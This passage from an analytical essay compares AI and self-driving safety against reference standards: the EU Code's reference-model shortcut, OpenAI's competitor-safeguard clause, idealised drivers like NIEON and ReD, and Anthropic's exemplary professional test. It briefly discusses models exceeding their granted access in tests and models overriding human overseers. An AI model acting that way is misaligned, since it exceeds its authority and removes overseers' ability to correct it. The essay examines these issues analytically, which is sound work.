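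That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a developer to define measurable levels of risk, decide which are acceptable and leave a safety margin. The developer may release a model only if its risks are acceptable. The comparison with another model is a shortcut within this process. It applies to one risk at a time, so a new model could be "similarly safe or safer" for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

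The comparison model must qualify as a "safe reference model". It must normally have been through the full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, but the Code makes an exception for models on the market before its publication on 10 July 2025.

The developer also needs to know the reference model well, including its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes that developers know their own models this well. For somebody else's model, the developer needs all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. A company therefore can't normally use a competitor's closed model as its reference, however safe that model seems.

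The new model must have no materially different way of causing the harm and no more than minor gains on relevant benchmarks, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to expect a material increase in risk. The developer must also allow a wide enough margin for measurement errors and missing information.

If a model qualifies, its developer does not have to get independent external evaluators to test it for that risk before release, or give such evaluators free access afterwards. The developer also does not have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the developer need not update that report every six months, as it otherwise must for its most capable models. It must still explain to the AI Office how the model and its reference model meet the conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months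 to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

This provision suits a release decision better than a relative grade does, because somebody normally has to judge the reference model's risks acceptable before anything can be compared with it. Models that were already on the market are an exception, and each company could use its own model from that period as a reference without assessing it under the Code. The chairs who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. But this exception is of little use for a company's newest and strongest model, which will usually score well above models from 2025.

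Gradual drift is a more lasting problem. Once a model that took the shortcut has completed the rest of the process, the Code does not seem to prevent it from becoming a reference for the next one. If five models in a row each score two points higher than the one before, and the developer treats each gain as minor, the fifth is ten points above the model that outsiders last tested. The condition about other reasonable grounds should rule this out, but only if somebody looks at the whole series. Comparing every new model with the last externally evaluated one would be safer.

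### When competitors lower their safeguards

A developer can also let its own safeguards depend on what its competitors release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models, and announced that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

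The clause was largely hypothetical then. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reported that, in the company's tests so far, even its most advanced models were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, with or without safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August the company had determined that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached a critical level of cybersecurity capability, and that it was rewriting the framework. A newer version may treat competitors differently.

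The argument for such a clause is based on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already there. If anyone can get dangerous instructions from a competitor's model, refusing to give them protects hardly anybody but inconveniences honest users, such as biologists. Some of those users may switch to the less careful competitor, giving it more money and influence. The Hand formula leads to a similar conclusion, since it counts only the harm a precaution would prevent.

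Marginal risk is a forecast, like the forecast that people will drive if regulators keep self-driving cars off the road. A developer can make it without assuming that the competitor's conduct is acceptable, so it does not repeat Quetelet's mistake. Fortune (2025) nevertheless reported criticism of OpenAI's clause, and there are good reasons to worry if several developers reason this way.

Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models. If both keep their safeguards, there are no attacks. If the first drops its safeguards, criminals use its model for 100 attacks a year. If the second then drops its safeguards too, there are 110. The second developer can truthfully say that it added only 10 attacks a year.

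If either developer restores its safeguards alone, most of the criminals will use the other model, and attacks will fall only from 110 to 100. Restoring both models' safeguards would prevent all 110. Judged by marginal risk, neither developer has much reason to act alone, even though the situation is far worse than the one they started from. Only an agreement or a law can easily reverse it.

OpenAI's conditions reduce this danger but don't remove it. Public acknowledgement would let governments and other companies respond. But the condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully is itself a test of marginal risk, and the second developer in the example might pass it. Being more protective than a careless competitor is also a weak requirement, since a company that refuses 30% of dangerous requests would meet it if the competitor refused 20%.

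The European Code contains a narrower rule based on the same idea. A developer doesn't have to meet the Code's security requirements for a model if anyone can download a more capable one. Those requirements mainly protect models against theft, and a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. The rule also makes sense because a model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it. A competitor's online service is different because the competitor can add safeguards later, and a developer that lowered its own safeguards to match should then restore them.

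For other risks, Samwald and colleagues list market analyses of other models' capabilities as one source of information, but the developer still has to decide whether the risks from its own model are acceptable. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it would have to justify that decision to the AI Office even after a competitor had released a riskier model.

### Safer than the last model

Comparisons between models from the same company are good at showing improvement. Suppose a company tests how often its models go beyond the access it has given them. The oldest model does so in 40% of 1,000 scenarios, the next in 4.2% and the newest in 4%.

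The drop from 40% to 4% is far too large to be an accident of which scenarios the testers chose, provided they tested the models in the same way. The difference between 4.2% and 4% is only 42 cases versus 40, which chance could easily produce.

Under AILuminate's rules, the newest model would be rated Very Good with the oldest model as the reference and Good with the middle one. But neither comparison shows whether 4% is acceptable. That depends on how often such situations arise in real use, how much damage the model could do in them and what other safeguards would stop it. If the newest model does a million tasks a day and has an opportunity to exceed its access in one of every 10,000, it will do so about four times a day at the rate in the test, compared with 40 times for the oldest model. Four times a day might be tolerable if the model only read a file it didn't need, but not if it could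 shut down a hospital's computers.

The size of the improvement is not enough to settle this. A model whose rate fell from 90% to 9% would have improved by the same proportion but would still exceed its access more than twice as often as the newest model in the example. The rate in real use may also be lower than in the test if the testers made it unusually easy for the model to exceed its access, or higher if the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual.

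### Other models as evidence of what is possible

Courts treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence, and evaluators can treat other models' results the same way. If a small model that anyone can download gives harmful answers to 2% of the prompts, a large company whose chatbot does so for 6% can hardly argue that 2% is impossible. AILuminate's reference comes from systems that did well, so it is better evidence of what is achievable than an average would be.

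The comparison works only if the reference system is also useful. Maple and colleagues note that a system that does nothing is trivially safe. A model may also avoid harmful answers because it misunderstands the requests. Ghosh and colleagues saw this in a pilot study with images, where some open systems seemed to be "safe by accident". A low violation rate from such a model doesn't show that a more capable one could match it and still be helpful.

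Capability also affects how much harm a violation does. A small model and a far more capable one may both give harmful answers to 2% of weapons prompts, but the small model's instructions might be useless while the more capable model's might work. Each answer counts only as violating or not, so the two models have the same violation rate and would be graded Good against each other. The more capable model would need a much lower rate to be as safe as the small one.

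Other models are weaker evidence that a remaining risk is worth taking. Users and strangers bear most of the harm from a chatbot's bad answers, so developers may omit a precaution even when it would be worth its cost. Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes, so a common failure may show only that developers train their models in similar ways. A failure that no benchmark tests for will not affect any relative grade. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed covered only risks that researchers had already identified and defined.

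The European Code defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of the most advanced models accept as the best at the time, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Developers who sign the Code have to evaluate their models by methods that are at least state of the art, so they can't defend a weak test by showing that everyone else runs the same one.

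Relative grades are most useful for choosing between systems. A school that has decided to give its pupils a chatbot should prefer a Very Good one to a Fair one, other things being equal. A developer can also use the grades to check whether a safeguard works. In the English results, both Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B were Fair without an output filter and Good with one. The reference was the same, so the filters must have reduced the violations. But a school that is still deciding whether its pupils should have a chatbot at all needs the violation rates and some idea of what the harmful answers could do to a child.

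## Idealised references

Nobody can observe an agent without ordinary failings, so evaluators who want an idealised reference have to build a model of one. They decide which failings to leave out, base the remaining abilities on data from real people, and put the model through the same situations as the system they are testing. Developers of self-driving cars have taken this idea furthest, because a computer can calculate whether a driver crashes from when the driver reacts and how hard he brakes.

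### A driver who never looks away

Waymo named its first model of this kind NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. A conflict is a situation in which road users will collide unless one of them acts urgently. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues write that this driver "does not exist in the human population", since nobody is always sober and watching the road.

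NIEON's reaction time depends on the situation. A driver approaching a green light expects crossing traffic to stop. If another car runs the red light, the driver reacts once enough evidence has built up against that expectation. Waymo's staff mark when this evidence begins and when it is complete. A statistical model then converts that interval into a reaction time, using recorded crashes and near-crashes of drivers who were looking at the road. NIEON then brakes, with or without swerving, at up to 8.3 metres per second squared, a limit also drawn from human crashes and near-crashes.

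Each of NIEON's abilities is therefore fairly ordinary for an attentive person. It is ideal because it shows them every time, like the law's reasonable person. Even this ideal involved a choice about how high to set the standard. Scanlon and colleagues place NIEON in the middle of a scale. Below it are the drivers in fatal crashes and the average driver's response. Above it are a driver at the limits of physics and perception and a driver who avoids every collision, which they consider infeasible.

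A model like this also makes up for the missing crash rate of sober, attentive drivers, because a computer can simulate such a driver in any situation.

Scanlon and colleagues took engineers' reconstructions of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and simulated them with Waymo's system in place of one of the drivers. In 39 simulations, the system had to respond to another road user's unexpected action. In three of these, a vehicle hit it from behind and no reaction would have helped. It avoided 20 of the other 36 collisions by driving cautiously early on, without any emergency manoeuvre. That left 16 conflicts in which to compare emergency reactions.

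Waymo's system prevented 12 of these 16 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 10 collisions and 84% for NIEON. The two extra collisions prevented are weak evidence on their own. If the two drivers were equally good and their outcomes differed in only two cases, there would be a one in four chance that both favoured Waymo's system. But it also had a lower injury risk in all six conflicts in which NIEON crashed, mainly because it reacted earlier. In three of those, NIEON had not started to brake or swerve before the impact.

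In one simulation, NIEON did slightly worse than the human driver in the real crash, who had been driving just below the speed limit. NIEON takes over from Waymo's system only when the conflict begins, and the system had been driving at the limit, so NIEON hit the other vehicle at a slightly higher speed.

Scanlon and colleagues designed the comparison with NIEON to isolate emergency reactions, and they say clearly that it covers nothing else. It therefore leaves out early caution, which prevented more collisions in their own simulations (20) than emergency manoeuvres did (12).

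### A more human reference

In June 2026 researchers from Waymo and Delft University of Technology published a successor, which Waymo calls ReD, for Reference Driver. It simulates the whole course of a driver's response, including changes of mind. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe a cycle that the simulated driver repeats until the danger is over:

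1. It estimates where the other vehicle is from how large the vehicle looks and how fast it seems to grow, and it misses growth that is too slow for a person to notice.
2. It imagines many paths the other vehicle could take, and gives more weight to paths that obey the rules of the road.
3. It adds up how badly its current plan is likely to turn out. The researchers call this quantity surprise.
4. Once the surprise passes a threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best. A good plan avoids collisions, keeps a safe distance, stays in lane and doesn't require harsh braking.
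5. It carries out the first step of the plan, with a delay of 0.2 seconds if it has to move its foot between pedals.

The researchers adjusted ReD by hand to match human behaviour when a car ahead brakes suddenly and when an oncoming car swerves into the driver's lane. They then tested it, without further adjustment, in a scenario where a car turns right at a red light without giving way. Its median reaction times in that scenario were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human medians from a driving simulator.

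ReD also crashes in situations where people crash. In a simulator study in Leeds, an oncoming car entered the participants' lane at one of three angles. At the middle angle, the car came straight at them and there was no obvious way to avoid it. Most participants collided, and ReD collided in about 82% of its runs. When ReD could consider ten times as many plans, its collision rate fell to about 52%.

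This makes ReD a better model of people but a less obvious ideal. Waymo presents it as a benchmark for how a careful and competent driver responds. But Schumann and colleagues matched it to the behaviour of drivers in earlier studies, including their collisions, without showing that those drivers were unusually careful or competent. A self-driving car that only equalled ReD would usually crash at the middle angle too.

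That might still be acceptable if nobody could have done better at the time. A version of ReD that treated its prediction of the other car's path as certain avoided every collision in the swerving scenarios. Schumann and colleagues point out that this strategy was better only in hindsight. If the oncoming driver had turned back early, the same swerve could have caused a crash.

### Two careful drivers who disagree

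Regulators also use idealised drivers in their rules. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, includes two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver as guidance on which crashes a person could have prevented. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) was the first published test of either model on real emergencies, and it applied both to 38 near-crashes from American roads.

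In each near-crash, another car cut in abruptly and the driver behind it braked in time. The researchers removed the driver's braking from the recording, kept the car at a constant speed, and used each model to determine when to brake. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

| | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
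| Timing compared with the real driver | Later in 27 of 34 | Earlier in 28 of 38 |
| Median difference | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The competent and careful driver model waits until the other car is more than 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its lane. The model then waits another 1.15 seconds, however fast the other car is moving sideways, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The delay was too long in the three crashes, where the other car cut in quickly.

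The Fuzzy Safety Model predicts the other car's path, then brakes in proportion to the danger. It often treated a small drift within a lane as the start of a lane change. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the real driver, and once it braked for a car two lanes away.

The real drivers' record is perfect partly because the researchers selected near-crashes. However, only three of the 685 events they started with were crashes, so this choice made little difference. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was closer to average or below-average drivers than to careful and competent ones. A model of a careful driver should at least avoid the crashes that these people avoided.

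Both faults could lead a regulator to the wrong verdict. If a self-driving car crashes and the slow model crashes too, the regulator may conclude that no careful person could have avoided the crash, even though an ordinary young driver did. The over-alert model could make a crash look preventable because it started braking at a wobble that no sensible person would have noticed. A car that imitated it would also brake for no visible reason, which could endanger the traffic behind.

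Calling a model careful therefore establishes very little until somebody has compared it with real behaviour. Three crashes that ordinary drivers avoided are enough to show that an ideal is too low. It is harder to show that an ideal is too high, because we cannot infer from ordinary drivers' timing how early an ideal driver would brake.

### The collision in Santa Monica

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how a Waymo car without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The car had just dropped somebody off at the school and was travelling at 17 mph. The limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles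 queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the road between it and a large SUV. She reported minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, braked hard and hit her at under 6 mph. According to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

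Waymo did not name the model or give its starting speed, but the model was very probably NIEON. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that the company used the predecessor of ReD, and Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) described its research on attentive drivers as peer-reviewed. If it was NIEON, the modelled human was also driving at 17 mph when the girl appeared, because NIEON takes its speed from the car under test.

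A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let $D$ be the distance between the car and the girl when she appeared, $v$ the car's speed, $t$ the reaction time and $a$ the deceleration. The speed at impact, $u$, then follows from

$$u^2 = v^2 - 2a(D - vt).$$

Suppose an attentive person takes one second to react and then brakes at 8.3 metres per second squared, NIEON's maximum. For that person to slow from 17 to 14 mph, $D$ must be about 8.7 metres. We can keep the person and the distance the same and change only the initial speed.

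| Speed when the girl appears | Result |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits her at 25 mph, before braking begins |
| 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits her at about 8 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops about 1.6 metres short |

The calculation ignores the girl's own movement and the time brakes take to reach full force. With a reaction time of half a second, a driver going 15 mph would hit her at about 10 mph, and the driver going 12 mph would still stop in time. So a person with slower reactions than the Waymo car could have avoided the collision by driving a little more slowly. The 14 mph figure can show that the car reacted well, but not that a careful driver would have done worse.

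Waymo's car may still have done very well compared with typical drivers on that street. It was 8 mph below the limit, and a person driving at the limit might have injured the girl badly. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs of the University of San Francisco said that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster impact would have been much more severe.

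Philip Koopman disagreed about the choice of comparison. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he said that a careful, competent person would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand or taken another route, and so would not have needed a panic stop. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wanted Waymo to release the video, which would show what the girl was doing before she ran out.

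The obvious objection to Koopman is hindsight. Once we know that a child ran out from between two cars, 17 mph seems too fast, but drivers pass thousands of queues from which nobody runs. A fair test uses only what a driver could have known beforehand, which includes some of the warning signs. NHTSA (2026), the regulator, lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, at the normal time for dropping children off. Slowing from 17 to 12 mph would have added only about five seconds per 100 metres. Whether all this was enough to require slowing down depends on how often children run out on streets like this one, and neither Waymo's statement nor the official documents include that figure.

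NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near the school. That is a question about the reasonable driver, and it cannot be answered using NIEON. Waymo says that ReD can show how a competent driver anticipates risks, but Schumann and colleagues say its limitations include the perception of pedestrians stepping into the road and reasoning about several road users hidden behind objects. The NTSB had not determined the cause of the collision by March, and both investigations were still open in June.

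### The exemplary professional

Language models have an idealised reference too. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in their training. Anthropic wants Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways Claude differs from such a person. It calls this the exemplary professional test.

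In the constitution's examples, an exemplary professional does careful work even if nobody will check it, admits mistakes, stays within the limits of the task and gives honest opinions that the client may not like. If the client is about to make a bad decision, the professional objects but normally respects the client's right to decide. Average conduct would not meet this standard, which Anthropic chose because AI systems are taking over more of society's work and it does not want the quality of that work to fall below what conscientious and competent people provide.

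The constitution also lists several ways Claude's circumstances differ from a human professional's. Claude often cannot verify who it is talking to or pause to consult a colleague, and some people repeatedly try to trick it. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

An evaluator could turn an idealised reference into a score. Suppose a model preparing a small company's accounts finds that last year's profits were overstated, and the owner tells it not to correct them. The evaluator could separately ask several respected accountants what an exemplary colleague would do. Their answers become a checklist: point out the error, explain the consequences, and refuse to put false figures in the new accounts. Markers who don't know which model they are grading then compare each model's conduct with the list.

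The accountants will probably agree on those three items but may well disagree about whether to warn the company's bank. If one panel requires a warning and another forbids it, the same model passes with one and fails with the other. If two panels agree on 85 of 100 cases, a model that scores 90 on one panel's checklist is not clearly better than one that scores 87, because the other panel's checklist could easily reverse their order.

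Asking more accountants would not necessarily help. Waymo could record the reactions of attentive drivers because a camera can show whether a driver's eyes are on the road. An evaluator has no comparable way to observe which accountants are exemplary, so they have to decide what good conduct is before choosing whom to ask, and the answers will partly reflect that decision.

### Where the legal comparison runs out

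Negligence law separates what people usually do from what they ought to do, which is a good objection to using an average driver or a typical chatbot as the yardstick. The distinction gives much less guidance about an ideal yardstick. The reasonable person is not perfect, so a system can fall short of perfection and still act reasonably. A model that scores 90% against the exemplary professional has not necessarily done anything wrong in the other 10% of cases. Some may be lapses that would make a human professional liable, while others may be good advice that the exemplary professional would have improved.

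Outperforming an idealised driver doesn't prove that a system drove safely either. Waymo's system outperformed NIEON in the Arizona simulations, and its car seems to have done so again in Santa Monica, but the car could still have been going too fast. Waymo chose which failings to remove from NIEON, and the comparison doesn't test for the others.

Disagreements about an ideal are also harder to resolve than disagreements about an average. Two researchers who disagreed about the average chest size of Scottish soldiers could have measured more soldiers, but two evaluators who disagree about whether an exemplary accountant would warn the bank can't settle it by counting accountants who do. Using an ideal avoids Quetelet's mistake of deriving a standard from a population, but it also means evaluators can't check the standard against that population.

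### Example or adviser?

Even if everyone agreed about what an ideal agent would do, a real agent might be wrong to copy it. In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson imagined a squash player who, after a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racket. Michael Smith used this example in *Internal Reasons* (1995) to distinguish two ways of learning from an ideal.

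If the ideal is an example, the player should do what a perfectly rational version of himself would do. That version isn't angry, so he walks over and shakes his opponent's hand. But if the real player walks over, he will lose control and hit his opponent. If the ideal is an adviser, the player should do what his perfectly rational self would want him to do in his actual state, which is to leave the court at once, even though the ideal player has no reason to leave himself.

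The same happens with drivers. A driver's stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 20 mph, with the braking used above, a driver who reacts in half a second stops in about 9.3 metres, while one who takes 1.5 seconds needs about 18.2 metres. A good adviser would tell the second driver to drive at about 11.5 mph, so that he could also stop in 9.3 metres. He would lose marks for following this advice in a test that rewarded driving at the same speed as the ideal driver.

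The second half of the exemplary professional test makes the professional less an example to copy and more an adviser. A human lawyer who has known a client for years may act on a single phone call. Claude can't verify who is calling, so the professional might advise Claude to ask for confirmation, even though an excellent lawyer in the same office wouldn't ask for it.

An adviser can be too lenient, though. In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a new book but would never get around to writing the review if he accepted. If we treat his laziness as a fact, he should decline so somebody else can write it. But he could write the review if he chose to, and it seems odd that his own laziness should excuse him. Similarly, the right advice to a driver who keeps looking at his phone is to put it away rather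 than to drive at 11 mph.

An adviser should therefore allow only for failings that the agent cannot correct in time. For an AI system, which failings these are depends on whether the advice is for the model or its developer. A model can't retrain itself in the middle of a conversation, so it has to work around its weaknesses. Its developer can often reduce them before the next release, and should not treat them as fixed.

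### The theory of the second best

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result about the same problem. If an economy has to meet several conditions to reach the best possible outcome, and one of them cannot be met, then meeting all the others is in general no longer the best policy. Suppose a city cannot charge drivers for the congestion they cause. If it could, charging train passengers the full cost of their journeys would be right. Without the congestion charge, full-cost fares may push people into cars, and cheaper tickets may be better.

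A simple case shows where this comes from. Let $x$ and $y$ be the amounts by which two traits differ from their ideal values, and let the quality of the outcome be

$$Q = -px^2 - qy^2 + 2rxy.$$

Here $p$ and $q$ measure how much each difference hurts and $r$ measures how much the traits interact, with $p$ and $q$ positive and $pq$ greater than $r^2$. The best possible outcome is $Q = 0$, with both traits ideal. If $x$ is stuck at some other value, the best choice of $y$ is

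$$y = \frac{r}{q}\,x.$$

With $p = q = 1$, $r = 0.5$ and $x = -2$, keeping $y$ at its ideal value of 0 gives $Q = -4$. Moving $y$ to $-1$ gives $Q = -3$, which is better, although both traits now differ from the ideal. If $r$ is zero, the traits don't interact, and the ideal value of $y$ is still the right target.

ReD provides a real example. People don't change their plans the instant something looks wrong, and Schumann and colleagues tried removing that delay from the model. This prevented the collisions at the intersection. But when the oncoming car only partly entered the lane, the faster version usually crashed, although most people and the full model escaped. Without the delay, the model braked while it was still uncertain which way the other car would go, came to a stop, and then couldn't move aside.

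Removing one human failing can also bring out another. Scanlon and colleagues cite research that found drivers not using their phones were more likely to be doing something else distracting. If we remove phone use from a model driver and leave the rest of his behaviour unchanged, he will be safer than real drivers would be under a phone ban.

We can't tell from the theorem alone which departures from the ideal are improvements. We also need to know how the traits interact. The value of some parts of the exemplary professional's conduct probably depends little on the model's other abilities. For example, a model should admit its mistakes whether it makes many or few. But the value of acting on its own judgement depends heavily on how good that judgement is.

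### Why oversight comes first

The constitution treats independent judgement in much this way. When Claude's aims conflict, Anthropic wants it to generally put "broad safety", which mainly means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI, before its other ethical aims. An ideal agent would hardly need such a rule, since by definition it would resist oversight only when it was right to.

Anthropic's reason is that training is still imperfect. A model could have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and correct them. The company accepts that a model which never resists oversight will not resist even when resisting would be good.

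Suppose a model is convinced in 1,000 cases that it should override the people in charge. Overriding them prevents one unit of harm when the model is right and causes ten when it is wrong. A perfect model prevents 1,000 units. A model that is right 95% of the time prevents 950 and causes 500, which is still a gain. At 90% it prevents 900 and causes 1,000, which is worse than never acting. The model breaks even at about 91%, and at present nobody can measure a model's judgement in such cases precisely enough to tell whether it is above that threshold.

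The model can't settle this by introspection either. The squash player can tell that he is angry, but flawed values may seem good to whoever holds them. An ideal adviser would know how good the model's judgement was, but Anthropic has to write one rule that works tolerably whether that judgement is good or bad.

The argument is weaker if the people in charge are careless or malicious, because their oversight then corrects less and may do harm. The constitution partly allows for this by letting Claude object openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but Claude should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape control. If Claude is wrong to refuse, people can usually do the task another way, whereas wrongful sabotage may be impossible to undo. Anthropic also describes the priority as suited to the present period of AI development. If researchers learned to verify a model's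 values reliably, that would remove the constraint that makes the rule second best.

### Ranking systems and finding shared faults

Idealised references are still useful. Suppose two self-driving systems each crash in 4 of 16 simulated conflicts, and NIEON avoids three of the first system's crashes but none of the second's. The engineers then know that the first system made mistakes an attentive person would not have made, which they couldn't learn from the totals alone. They can use this comparison without deciding how many crashes are acceptable.

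An ideal can also reveal a fault that everyone shares. If every leading chatbot praises bad business plans, comparing the chatbots with each other will show only which one does it least. Comparing them with people won't help much if most people are too polite to object. An evaluator who asks what an honest adviser would say can mark all the chatbots down. AILuminate's 0.1% limit for its top grade has a similar use, since no system in the first results met it.

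Rankings are less reliable when evaluators count the ways a model resembles the ideal. For example, two models that read X-rays might both miss some fractures when the image is blurred. The first reports on blurred images anyway and is sometimes wrong, while the second sends them to a person. An exemplary radiologist would read the blurred images and sign the reports, so an evaluator using a checklist of the radiologist's behaviour would give the first model an extra point for finishing the job. If the evaluator instead asked the radiologist what a model with this weakness should do, the second model would get the point.
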